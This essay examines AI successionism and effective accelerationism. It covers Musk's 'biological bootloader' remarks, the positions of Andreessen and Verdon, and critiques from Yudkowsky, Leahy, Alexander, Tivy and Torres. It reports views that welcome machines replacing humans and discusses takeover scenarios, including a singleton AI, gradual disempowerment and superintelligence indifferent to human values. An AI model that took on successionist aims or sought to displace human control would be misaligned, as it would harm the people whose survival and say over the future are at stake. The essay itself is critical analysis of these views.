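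It is hard to tell how common such views are. Vox calls them "not a fringe view" and says they are becoming highly influential. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers often talk this way at dinners and parties, and that some think people who favour humans have caught a "mind virus". Lanier still estimated that few people hold the belief, but he worried about them because of the positions they occupy. The guest list in New York doesn't show how common the views are, since people attend events for many reasons. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

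Vox says e/acc amplified successionism, and names Andreessen and Garry Tan among e/acc's supporters. E/acc's founders did spread the idea that biology has no special claim on the future. But Andreessen and Tan have praised e/acc while promising that technology will serve people, so their support is weak evidence that they want machines to replace humans.

### Musk's biological bootloader

On 3 August 2014, a date given in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Elon Musk posted that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". Quotewise records him adding that this was, unfortunately, "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on, then hands over control to it.

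Musk used the bootloader image again on 5 October 2026, this time more favourably, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The post drew more than five million views. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and concluded that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Musk had finally revealed his true views. According to Torres, Dean Ball of OpenAI summarised Musk's position a few days later as the claim that people are building a "successor species", and asked Andreessen and another user whether they agreed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) was more restrained, reporting that Musk had recast his old warning but was still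 concerned about the risks of AI.

Musk had stopped describing the bootloader's job as a misfortune, but he didn't say in his post what he thinks should happen to people once the superintelligence is on its way. An ordinary bootloader has nothing to do after the operating system starts, but it normally stays on the disk. The post is therefore compatible with human extinction and also with humans living on comfortably while machines explore the galaxy.

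Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionist" much more widely, including to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wants to give scientists time to solve the alignment problem before anyone builds a superintelligence. Alexander opposes a permanent ban, which he says would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". But by Torres's account, Alexander wants the transformation only for those who choose it, which is very different from accepting the extinction of people who don't.

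Musk gave a fuller account of his views in an interview that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026. In the Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he again suggests that humans may be a bootloader, and expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over or more. But he says he is still on the human team. He thinks a superintelligence would ideally look after humanity, and that its makers could give it the goal of maximising all humans' freedom of action.

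## The view that acceleration will serve humans

Elon Musk wants the makers of a superintelligence to instruct it to look after people. Other supporters of acceleration expect a similar result from ordinary commerce. They reason that people will own the machines or buy what they produce, and that hardly anyone keeps paying for a machine that harms them.

A good deal of history supports this view. For most of the past, about half of all children died before growing up, and today about one in 25 does. Vaccines, sewers and fertiliser account for much of that improvement, and their inventors kept little of the value they created. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2 percent of the value of a new technology. If AI follows the same pattern, a company that sells a cure for Alzheimer's disease will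 get rich, and everyone else combined will gain about fifty times as much.

Delaying AI therefore does harm. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, having it a year sooner would save 6 million people. Andreessen calls the deaths that result from delaying AI "a form of murder". That is an exaggeration, but anyone who wants to slow AI down does have to account for those deaths.

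The same calculation can also weaken his argument. If hurrying added one chance in a thousand of killing everyone alive, the expected toll would be 8.3 million deaths, more than the year would save. Counting only people alive now, expected deaths equal lives saved at an added risk of about 0.07 percent, so the case for speed depends heavily on how much risk it adds. Verdon declined to estimate that risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, saying that civilisation is too chaotic for such estimates and that evolution has biased people towards imagining frightening futures. He may be right on both points, but chaos also makes the benefits hard to forecast, and he was willing to forecast those.

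### What Andreessen promises

Andreessen wants growth to benefit people and wants there to be many more of them, a position far from machine succession. He borrows the economist Julian Simon's idea that people are "the ultimate resource", because a larger population has more ideas. He thinks the Earth could hold 50 billion people or more, with others settling new planets.

Andreessen also writes that everyone should reach the energy consumption of rich countries and then increase it a thousandfold. At American levels of use, today's population would then need roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ watts, more than half of what the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so most of the machinery would have to run off Earth. Verdon would welcome this increase too, but Andreessen wants it because he thinks more energy lets more people live better lives.

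Andreessen expects people to work alongside machines, and says he believes in "Augmented Intelligence" just as much as in artificial intelligence. He argues that a worker with a clever machine produces more, so employers will pay that worker more, and the worker's spending will create jobs for others. He expects this to continue without limit because human wants have no limit. He dislikes the idea of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals". Andreessen's future is humane, but it depends on people continuing to have work that others will pay them to do.

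He is less convincing about who will be in charge. He grants that machines already make decisions for us, but answers that the wealth they create gives us more freedom than we lose. He also writes that people "will always be the masters of technology". He argues that wages will rise, but gives no comparable argument that people will keep the final say. Higher wages wouldn't guarantee that, since even a rich person can have very little say in how a country is run.

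His firm still promotes the message. On 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), in which the firm's two founders answer listeners' questions about the essay.

### Verdon's four paths

Verdon also promises that AI will make people healthier and richer, but he is much less particular about who the people of the future will be. In the July 2026 interview on Manifold, he began by saying that a species that never changes will stop suiting its surroundings, but one that changes quickly keeps less and less of what it was. He saw four ways for humanity to deal with this trade-off.

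If people stay as they are biologically, Verdon expects them to become less and less fit and die out. They could instead change their genes quickly, perhaps guided by an AI. He gave the example of settling Mars, where gravity is weaker. Natural selection could adapt the settlers only if huge numbers of them suffered and died, which genetic engineering might prevent. People could also merge with machines through wearable devices or implants, and Verdon thinks phones and smartwatches have already started this. The last possibility is machines with no tie to humans, existing perhaps in a halo of computers around the Sun.

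Verdon expects life to take all four paths, and he said he was "at peace" with that. He reasoned that anything that can happen will happen, and nobody has the power to stop it. As a general rule, this is false. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and thirty years later nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, because most people find the idea repellent and many countries ban it. AI is far more profitable than human cloning and will be harder to restrain, but people can change those incentives.

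People who decline to accelerate do not always die out. When Verdon spoke of people who refuse to climb the Kardashev scale, his host, Steve Hsu, remarked that they could always join the Amish, the Christian communities that do without much modern technology. The Amish population of North America has more than doubled since 2000. But the Amish have neighbours who respect their farms and a state that protects them. Unmodified humans might last a long time among superior machines, but somebody would have to ensure that they received similar respect and protection.

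Of these futures, Verdon prefers what he called a "symbiotic outcome", in which neither people nor machines are parasites on the other. Researchers usually talk about aligning machines with human wishes, but he also wants human culture to support the persistence of machines. In return, AI would help people live longer and become more intelligent. He pointed out that patients with complicated illnesses already get more time and sometimes better answers from an AI than from a doctor. He would "absolutely" upload his own mind to a computer, and he advises a company that scans brains for this purpose, though so far it has succeeded only with flies.

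A symbiosis can last even as one partner loses its independence. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. By Verdon's standard of persistence, they have done extremely well. But their ancestors had thousands of genes, and human mitochondria have only 37, because the host has taken over nearly everything else. They can no longer live outside a cell. Humans could enter a lasting partnership with machines and end up similarly reduced and dependent.

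### Whether Verdon changed his mind

Fridman asked Verdon in 2023 whether he was afraid that AI would replace humans. Verdon answered that in the "most likely future" humans would augment themselves with AI and coexist with other AI with no biological anchor. He acknowledged that "we may dilute ourselves" by adding many AI workers, but thought people would accept this because it would make them richer. He expected anyone who refused to fall behind, and pictured them giving up technology and going back to the forest.

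Verdon described both merged humans and independent machines in 2023. In 2026 he no longer says which path is most likely, and he predicts that people who refuse to change will die out, whereas before he pictured them living in the woods. He also talks more about what humans owe machines, though he had already asked Fridman why only biological intelligences should have free speech.

This evidence suggests that Verdon has changed his emphasis but hardly changed his position. He told Fridman that the world would converge on whatever arrangement of matter produces the most growth. Someone who believes this can hope the arrangement includes people, but has already agreed to accept whatever wins. He and Andreessen would therefore differ if growth harmed human welfare. Suppose independent machines captured more energy by taking over farmland. Andreessen would have to call this a disaster, given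 the values in his manifesto. Verdon would presumably regret the suffering but, by his own measure, still count the result as an advance for civilisation.

### How competition is meant to keep people safe

Both men rely on markets to keep AI useful to people. Andreessen quotes Adam Smith's remark that the butcher and the baker provide our dinner out of regard for their own interest. On Manifold, Verdon called the result "emergent altruism". A baker who cares only about money still serves customers well, because they can go elsewhere. Verdon sees no reason this would change if the baker were a machine. He says companies are already intelligences made of people and computers, and that trade keeps them useful to everyone else.

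Verdon told Fridman that an AI system stays in use only while somebody pays to run it, and that customers pay for systems that do what they want. He compared this to how people turned wolves into dogs. He also said that whoever deploys a system should be legally liable for the damage it does. Companies would then look for reliable systems, and independent auditors would appear to tell them which those are. He thought this would produce safer AI than regulations, which he expected the largest companies to write for their own benefit.

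Markets can do this only while buyers have a choice, so Verdon also wants to keep the competitors roughly equal. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capability, because a company or country that gets far ahead can model the others well enough to predict and control them. He recommends open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, though he admits it is not a perfect remedy. He would also like everyone to own a personal AI and the hardware it runs on, and he proposed a "Second Amendment for AI compute", after the American right to bear arms.

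Verdon is right to fear an AI monopoly, and customers do punish products that fail them in obvious ways. But market pressure works less well against failures that hurt other people. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a system with a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and spending more than that on prevention would be unprofitable. Insurance requirements could help, but a legislature would have to impose them.

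Spreading AI around is also risky. An organisation that controls a dangerous system might have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it. If a thousand organisations each had that chance independently, the risk that at least one would cause a catastrophe in a given year would be 63 percent. Verdon answers that good AI will defend against bad AI in a permanent game of cat and mouse. This may work well for software, where defenders can patch a flaw once they know of it, but it would work less well for any attack that is much easier to launch than to stop. Verdon considers the dangers of concentrated power with much more care than the dangers of spreading it.

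The comparison with dogs depends on who does the selecting. Dogs became friendly because people controlled which wolves bred. People now choose which AI systems survive, but a growing share of the customers may be AI systems, buying data, computing power and services from one another. They would select for whatever was useful to them, and a company run by AI could buy without regard to whether its suppliers were good for people.

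Fridman raised a related objection from Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who agrees that AI is going through an evolutionary process but expects natural selection to favour machines over people. Verdon replied that humans and AI together are a very powerful combination, and it was not clear to him that AI alone would beat it. The history of chess is evidence that it could. For some years after a computer first defeated the world champion in a match, in 1997, a strong player working with a program could beat the program alone, but today's programs are so good that a human partner mostly adds mistakes.

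### The exchange with roon

In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon challenged Verdon's belief in lasting competition, arguing that one superior replicator could take almost all the resources. Verdon answered that such a singleton would lack the variance to survive change.

Roon was using e/acc's own picture of evolution to argue against e/acc. If whatever grows fastest comes to dominate, small advantages in growth become overwhelming. After a century, a machine whose resources grow by 10 percent a year will have about 105 times as much as a rival that started with the same amount and grew by 5 percent. The rival can fall this far behind without being attacked, and once resources run short it may lose even its small share.

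Verdon can point to many cases where uniformity was fatal. Many Irish farmers in the 1840s grew a single variety of potato, and when a blight arrived that could kill it, they had nothing else to rely on. He can also say that evolution has never produced one organism that is best at everything, which is why organisms as different as grass and whales both exist.

But a singleton could control everything without being uniform. It could try many designs at once, keep the ones that worked and scrap the rest. Verdon described this method to Fridman when he said that a company may have two units work on similar technology and then prune the weaker one. He doubts that a central controller could absorb enough information to run the world well. His doubt is reasonable if the controller resembles a single overworked chief executive, but it is weaker if the controller can copy itself and delegate.

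Even if Verdon is right that the singleton would eventually fail, people could be gone by then. An AI that took over this century and failed after a thousand years would fail too late to help anyone it had displaced, and its successors would probably be other machines. The movement bases its case for variety on Fisher's theorem, which does not determine who the survivors will be either.

Even if Verdon is right and thousands of rival AIs flourish for ever, their diversity does not imply that humans will survive. In the late nineteenth century the European powers kept one another in check, much as Verdon would want. In 1884 and 1885 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for dividing up Africa, and no African ruler took part. Competition between the European powers did not protect Africans, and it probably made the scramble for territory faster.

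Weak parties sometimes live safely among strong ones. Luxembourg has about 680,000 people and could not realistically fight off its neighbours, but they leave it alone because they trade with it and have signed treaties that protect it. Humans surrounded by many competing AIs would need a similar arrangement. The market could provide the trade if people still had something to sell, but it could not provide the treaties.

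### What a person's work would be worth

Andreessen thinks people will always have work. He relies on comparative advantage, an idea the economist David Ricardo worked out in 1817, and claims that in a free market it "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology".

Ricardo's point is that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything. For example, a machine might be able to write 100 pages of legal research or cook 20 meals in an hour, while a person can write 1 page or cook 2 meals. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up 5 pages of research for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a page. If they trade at 2 pages a meal, the machine gives up 2 pages for each meal instead of 5, and the person gets 4 pages for an hour's cooking instead of the 1 they could have written. Both are better off, so the person still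 has a job.

This shows that both sides gain by trading, but not that the person gains enough to live on. Suppose a person needs $40 a day to live, and a machine can do the same day's work for $10. No employer will pay the person more than $10, since an extra machine would be cheaper. At $10 the person can find work, and trade continues as Andreessen says it will, but the wage is $30 a day less than the person needs.

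Something like this happened to horses. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses in 1960 could pull a cart as well as earlier horses could, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

In a 2024 reply, the economist Noah Smith pointed out that computing power for AI is limited, so its owners will put it to the most valuable uses. If demand pushed the rent of the machine in the example up to $60 a day, employers would pay a person $50 for the same work. This shortage, which accelerationists want to end, could protect wages for years because chip factories and power stations take a long time to build. But a machine that costs $10 a day to provide and rents for $60 is very profitable, so people will keep building more until the rent falls.

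Andreessen would also dispute the $40 cost of living. He expects technology to make physical goods as cheap as pencils, and if the cost of living fell to $8, a $10 wage would more than cover it. That could happen, but the machine would probably get cheaper too. If both costs fell by 80 percent, the person would need $8 and earn $2, which covers a quarter of their needs, the same as before. Cheaper goods would solve the worker's problem only if the things people need fell in price faster than the machines did. Machines also need some of those things, such as land and energy.

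He also says that 300 years of history prove that technology raises wages. Over the long run it has, but workers gained little in the early decades of British industrialisation. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Wages caught up later, when factories needed skilled and literate people to run the machines. Past inventions raised the value of human work because they depended on it, and the worry is that AI could eventually operate without it.

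People might live on something other than wages. If everyone in the example owned enough shares in the machine economy to receive $30 a day, they would be fine. Paying that to 8.3 billion people would cost about $91 trillion a year, roughly three-quarters of everything the world now produces. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the payments would take under 8 percent of output and be easily affordable. Andreessen sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Whether the people who controlled the money would agree to pay is a political question, and people without jobs would have less power to insist on it.

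### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit, who offered the psychological explanation of successionism, published a paper on this loss of power with Raymond Douglas and colleagues. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI seizes control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of voting and consumer choice, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. These people can strike, emigrate or refuse orders, so even a dictator has to keep a good many of them reasonably content. Culture also depends on people, since an idea that ruins everyone who holds it will have few believers left.

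AI could remove that dependence a little at a time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper machines gains on its competitors. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what citizens think, and some countries that depend on oil revenue already behave this way. AI systems could eventually write most of what people read, and pass ideas among themselves. Each change would make the others harder to resist. People who had lost their economic importance would have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer needed them could let their legal protections lapse. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could become irreversible and leave people unable to meet even their basic needs.

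This argument directly challenges Verdon's mechanism because competition drives the whole process. A company that kept people in charge out of kindness would lose to one that did not. Nobody would have to build a singleton, and open-source AI would help every firm replace its workers sooner. The argument is mostly conceptual, though, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for the outcome.

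Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted this would happen if developers found a cheap way to make each AI do what its user wants. People would then have superb advisers. They could ask where events were heading and use their AIs to vote, invest and negotiate accordingly. Verdon's wish for everyone to own a personal AI would fit well with this.

Kulveit had heard versions of this reply many times. A few days after the paper came out, he compared such conversations to a shell game. Someone says that the government will make sure people keep their share of the economy, but appeals to something else when asked how people will keep control of the government. Kulveit has a point, but so does Greenblatt, because people who can see a danger coming sometimes act together to stop it, and good advisers would help them see it. The advice would be worth most while people could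 still act on it, and even excellent advice would leave them in a weak position if they had already lost that power.

Retired people are a more encouraging precedent. Many of them produce little that anyone pays for, but rich democracies still give them pensions. They vote, and they earned their pensions under rules that younger people expect to benefit from later. The second reason would apply less well to humans replaced by machines, because the machines would not later draw pensions themselves. Voting might still protect humans, as long as votes continued to decide who governs.

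Norway's experience suggests that it matters when people secure their claims. It discovered a giant oil field in 1969, when it was already a settled democracy with strong trade unions and an honest civil service. The government later put much of the revenue into a public fund, now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. In several countries that struck oil under less accountable governments, the rulers kept the money. An accelerationist who wants AI to serve humans therefore has good reason to settle who owns the machines, and who can vote on them, while employers and governments still need people. That would take legislation, and so would Verdon's Second Amendment for computing power, which would protect people only if a government enforced it.

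## The view that replacing humans would be a disaster

Laws about who owns the machines matter only to people who want humans to keep a place in the future. Opponents of machine succession say the founders of effective accelerationism never gave a good reason to give up that place. They argue that the movement confuses what is likely with what is good, and measures progress without considering the people it is supposed to benefit.

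### Whether a trend deserves help

David Hume observed in 1740 that writers on morality tended to describe how things are and then, without explanation, say how they ought to be. He thought this step needed a justification. For example, the fact that smoking causes cancer is a reason to stop only for someone who wants to avoid cancer.

Verdon and bayeslord take the same step in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. To justify it, they would need a premise such as "people ought to assist whatever physics makes likely", which hardly anyone believes. The imaginary doctor in the comments on the *Notes* who declines to treat a woman's cancer is acting on that premise.

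A supporter can answer that cancer destroys life, whereas e/acc wants life to expand. This answer relies on Verdon's other premise, that life and intelligence are good, but that premise may not justify treating the patient. If only the total amount of life and intelligence matters, the doctor should treat her only when doing so would add more to the total than spending the money elsewhere, perhaps on a data centre. Most of us think he should treat her because she is ill and he can help.

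The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, warned against looking to evolution for moral guidance in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He pointed out that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the climate cooled enough, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that societies improve morally by resisting "the cosmic process" rather than imitating it. He later compared civilisation to a garden, which lasts only as long as a gardener keeps the wild plants out.

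The philosopher John Dewey objected in 1898 that the gardener is part of nature too. The same point would not help Verdon, because if everything people do belongs to the cosmic process, so do safety regulations and protests against data centres. A worldwide ban on advanced AI would break no law of thermodynamics, so thermodynamics cannot make it wrong.

Verdon believes that nobody has the power to stop progress. If so, his opponents can do no lasting harm, and he has little reason to argue with them. His answer, on Manifold, is that people can still decide not to cause "unnecessary suffering" on the way. This is a sensible reply, since medicine is worthwhile even though everyone eventually dies. But it implies that people can choose the pace of progress, and they have no reason to hurry towards an outcome just because it is inevitable.

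Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that there is even less reason to hurry on a cosmic scale. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, waiting a century would use up one ten-millionth of that time. If people used the century to reduce the chance of permanent ruin by one in a thousand, they would gain 10,000 times as much as they lost. Verdon worries about asteroids, but impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs come perhaps once in 100 million years, so the risk in any century is about one in a million.

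A war during the wait would be a more serious danger, and a century's delay would be dreadful for people who are ill now. But their illness is a reason to hurry because they are suffering, and Verdon does not want to measure suffering.

### Energy as a measure of worth

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, 20 trillion times the roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts that human civilisation uses, but nobody thinks it is 20 trillion times as valuable. One possible correction is to divide power by mass, as the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson does when he ranks stars, organisms and societies by complexity.

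| | Power (watts) | Mass (kilograms) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.0002 |
| Humanity, with its buildings, roads and machines | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.02 |
| A human brain | 20 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Humanity, counting only people's bodies | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 50 |
| A hair dryer | 1,500 | 0.5 | 3,000 |

Per kilogram, civilisation now uses 100 times as much power as the Sun produces, or 250,000 times as much if only the mass of human bodies is counted. By the same measure, however, a hair dryer uses about 200 times as much power as a human brain.

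Verdon would object to both comparisons. He counts only the free energy that a system captures and uses to sustain itself and grow, which excludes stars and hair dryers but not plants. Plants and algae capture roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ watts through photosynthesis, more than six times what civilisation uses, and they use it to stay alive and grow. That would score 0.81 on Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale, against humanity's 0.73, so a planet with plants and algae but no people would rank above human civilisation.

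Verdon sometimes uses total intelligence as his measure, and he could count it alongside power. Either way, two equally intelligent civilisations with the same power supply would score the same, even if they differed in almost everything people care about. One might run hospitals and concert halls, and the other prison camps.

Energy use is a reasonable guide to welfare where people have very little energy, since refrigerators, water pumps and operating theatres all need power. The connection weakens as countries get richer. Americans use at least five times as much energy per person as Costa Ricans but do not live longer.

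When people in Berkeley ask Verdon why he wants to maximise suffering, he asks them what suffering is. He told Steve Hsu on Manifold that, from the standpoint of physics, it's "not even an objective thing". This confuses two meanings of "objective" that the philosopher John Searle distinguished. A headache is subjective in that it exists only if someone feels it, but whether a particular man has a headache is a matter of fact, and other people can gather evidence about it. In 2013, Tor Wager and colleagues reported a pattern of brain activity that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth in volunteers with better than 90 percent accuracy.

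Verdon wants to maximise how long civilisation persists, but civilisation, like suffering, does not appear in the equations of physics. The equations can't be used to determine which collection of matter counts as civilisation, or whether it has survived if machines have replaced everyone in it. Someone has to decide what is worth preserving before anyone can measure how long it lasts.

Verdon is more convincing when he calls pain a signal of danger. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves, and many die young. But the value of relieving pain doesn't depend on what the signal is for. An old woman with a few days to live, in severe pain from an incurable disease, has an excellent reason to want morphine, even though her pain can no longer help her survive and the morphine won't help her pass anything on.

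Verdon seems to agree in practice. In the same interview, he objected to the doomers' policies because they would cause suffering and oppression, and defended decentralised AI because it would prevent wars and save lives. These are good reasons, but they are hard to express in terms of energy.

### What Verdon and his opponents disagree about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, has warned for some two decades that a superhuman system could kill everyone. In December 2023 he considered whether to debate Verdon, but wasn't sure what they would debate. As far as he could tell, they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, and Verdon simply approved of an outcome that Yudkowsky thought terrible.

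Verdon's approval of machines replacing humans depends on his prediction that the machines will be conscious. He thinks unconscious machines will lose the competition. Yudkowsky doesn't expect the successors to be conscious. He believes that an AI could be brilliant and care about nothing that people value, and that developers don't know how to prevent this.

Yudkowsky described what an accelerationist would have to say for their disagreement with him to be about facts rather than values. They would have to predict that almost any AI would care about other sentient minds and would improve only those humans who asked for it, and promise to back off if convinced that this was false. Such a person would share Yudkowsky's basic values but have a much more optimistic forecast.

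Liron Shapira's *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* also mixes facts and values. Shapira's guest gives a 30 percent chance that superintelligence will supersede humanity, and is fine with that. But one of the main disagreements they identified was over the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If the thesis is false, and great intelligence brings good values, being superseded is much less alarming.

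Verdon debated Connor Leahy, the co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture. Machine Learning Street Talk released their three-hour debate in February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. Leahy began by asking whether governments should ban any technology at all, and Verdon eventually conceded that they might have to ban some.

Much of the argument was about whether growth can be a final goal. Leahy used the example of false vacuum collapse, from physics. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if it isn't, a transition to a lower state would spread at nearly the speed of light, releasing energy and destroying everything it reached. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's account scathing about Leahy, he asked whether a movement that wants to maximise free energy should therefore want the collapse.

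The viewer thought this was an unfair trick, because any goal becomes absurd if someone takes it far enough. A person who loved only puppies, for example, would never grow any food. Another viewer replied that Leahy cares what happens at the extreme because he expects a superintelligence to take its goal that far. The example is fair against anyone who offers energy as an objective measure of what is good. Verdon could object that nothing would be left to use the energy, but he would then be admitting that he wants energy for the sake of something else. According to Mowshowitz's *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, Verdon briefly admitted during the debate that growth and free energy were not his only final values.

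At another point, Leahy said that he cared about happiness and friendship, and Verdon replied that people like friendship because they evolved to. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought". The viewer thought this was unfair, and it was if Verdon meant only to explain where friendship comes from, but not if he meant that friendship matters only because it helped people survive and reproduce. Sexual desire evolved because it spreads genes, but couples who use contraception aren't mistaken about what they want.

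Mowshowitz found Verdon more reasonable in conversation than online, and thought that he, Verdon and Leahy had remarkably similar views of how the world works. But he complained that Verdon kept switching between modest claims and much bolder ones. Readers of the *Notes* face the same difficulty, because the claim that growth has done people a great deal of good is much easier to accept than the claim that growth is what makes anything good.

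### Why particular people matter

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Parents would refuse to exchange their daughter for a child they knew to be cleverer and happier. If Cohen is right, then even if machine successors were better than people, that would not settle whether people should make way for them.

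People also have projects that a successor can't finish for them. Someone halfway through raising a family or writing a history of their village wants to finish, and would gain nothing from a superior civilisation that did something else.

Larry Page reportedly called this kind of loyalty to humans speciesist. The worry is that preferring one's own kind has excused a great deal of cruelty, and preferring humans might excuse more. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Alexander (2024) responds by imagining an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans and presumably conscious, with hopes. Alexander bets that even Page would want humanity to win. He also asks whether Native Americans were racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and finds that a very strange use of the word.

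Alexander concludes that the rights to life, liberty and property come first, regardless of who is more intelligent. This seems right. People can defend themselves without believing they are better than their attackers, and they can respect the rights of machines while insisting on their own.

Some of the bloggers and philosophers who oppose replacement are open to certain kinds of successor. Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs if they were conscious, lived as distinct individuals, cared about things like art, philosophy and science, and did not take over by force. Daniel Faggella also wants successors to be conscious, but Alexander sets more conditions and doubts that AI will meet them by default. Millions of copies of one model might behave more like a hive than a nation. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI built to pursue one goal efficiently might have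 no use for it.

He also thinks that building a successor we could be proud of would take the same work as building an AI that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. If so, even those who want machines to inherit the world should want developers to solve the alignment problem first.

Wolf Tivy, an editor at Palladium, defends human agency in his 2023 essay for the magazine, *Make Yourself Human Again*. He writes that anyone who takes advanced AI seriously and still wants to accelerate is asking for human extinction. He found that most accelerationists he questioned either assumed technology would turn out well, without much curiosity about why, or openly accepted extinction.

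Tivy thinks nobody has properly answered Nick Land, so he uses Land's own view of evolution to argue against people who welcome replacement. He argues that life advances through small units that act for their own benefit. Someone who gives up a family and career to serve the growth of intelligence in general gets nothing back and loses ground to people who look after themselves, so natural selection works against such devotion. Tivy also suspects that accelerationists talk about inevitability to demoralise their opponents. He says that if people really can do nothing about the distant future, they might as well get on with living well.

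Tivy's essay is a good answer to the view that evolution requires people to step aside, but a weaker defence of human survival. He advises readers to pursue their own ambitions and leave the destiny of the species to God. People who follow this advice can still end up in a race that kills them all, a possibility he accepts as "part of the game".

### Uploading, merging and the end of the species

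Humanity could also disappear without anyone using force. In 2024 South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each, roughly a third of what a population needs to replace itself. If the whole world settled at that rate, the population would fall from 8.3 billion to about 280,000 in ten generations. Alexander describes two futures, and in the more hopeful one humans may die out partly because they find robots more fun than one another, while the robots colonise the galaxy and remember humanity fondly.

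Émile Torres also objects to a gentle end for humanity. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that the word "successionism" hides how many people in Silicon Valley want to end the human species. Many of them want to become the successors themselves, by merging with AI or uploading their minds to computers, and reject building a separate race of machines to take over. Torres gives the example of Sam Altman, who has argued that people will have to merge with machines to survive and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for digitising. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that uploads might one day help humanity to "transcend its physical limitations", though he also says they carry risks.

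Torres divides the programme into two steps: creating or becoming a new species, and then replacing humanity with it. Some people want only the first step and expect biological humans to live alongside the new species, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks they are fooling themselves, because posthumans would run everything and have no use for ordinary people, who would still be using resources that posthumans could put to other purposes.

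Whether uploading would be a disaster depends on whether a person survives it. Suppose a machine scans a man's brain and starts a perfect copy while he is still alive. He and the copy can talk to each other, so the copy seems to be someone else. If that would still be true when the scan destroys his body, uploading everyone would kill everyone and leave only imitations. But if a person is a pattern of thought and memory that can move from brain to computer, *Homo sapiens* could go extinct without anyone dying. Torres's argument about the species is correct in both cases.

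Merging with AI would also be difficult. Alexander points out that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in someone's arm. Connecting a brain to an AI closely enough to matter might mean rewiring so much of the brain that little of the original person remained. Alexander slightly overstates the history, since about a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve. But these implants restore an ordinary human ability and don't require altering most of the brain.

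A defender of coexistence can reply that posthumans would give up very little by sharing. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation spread around the Sun could leave the whole planet to humans and still have almost all of the light. Yudkowsky answered a similar argument about AI in 2024 by saying that being able to spare something doesn't mean being willing to give it away. His example was Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who was then worth about $170 billion. The same fraction of his fortune would be about $77, but Arnault doesn't give that amount to everyone who wants it.

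Posthumans would therefore need a motive for sparing people. Those who had once been human might have one, since they would remember human lives and perhaps have human parents or children. Torres assumes, much as Verdon does, that whoever stops being useful will soon be gone. But families care for members who aren't useful, and people protect some forests and whales that they could profit from cutting down or killing. People have also driven many other species to extinction, so Torres is right to demand more than good intentions. Coexistence is possible, but its supporters have to explain who would enforce it once ordinary humans no longer could.

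### Defensive acceleration

Connor Leahy ended his debate with Verdon by comparing technological progress to rolling dice. If one face means death and nobody removes it, the player will eventually die. With a 1 percent chance of disaster on each roll, the player has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rolls and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. Verdon agreed that people should improve their institutions but thought it was far too early to restrict AI. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the right time had come.

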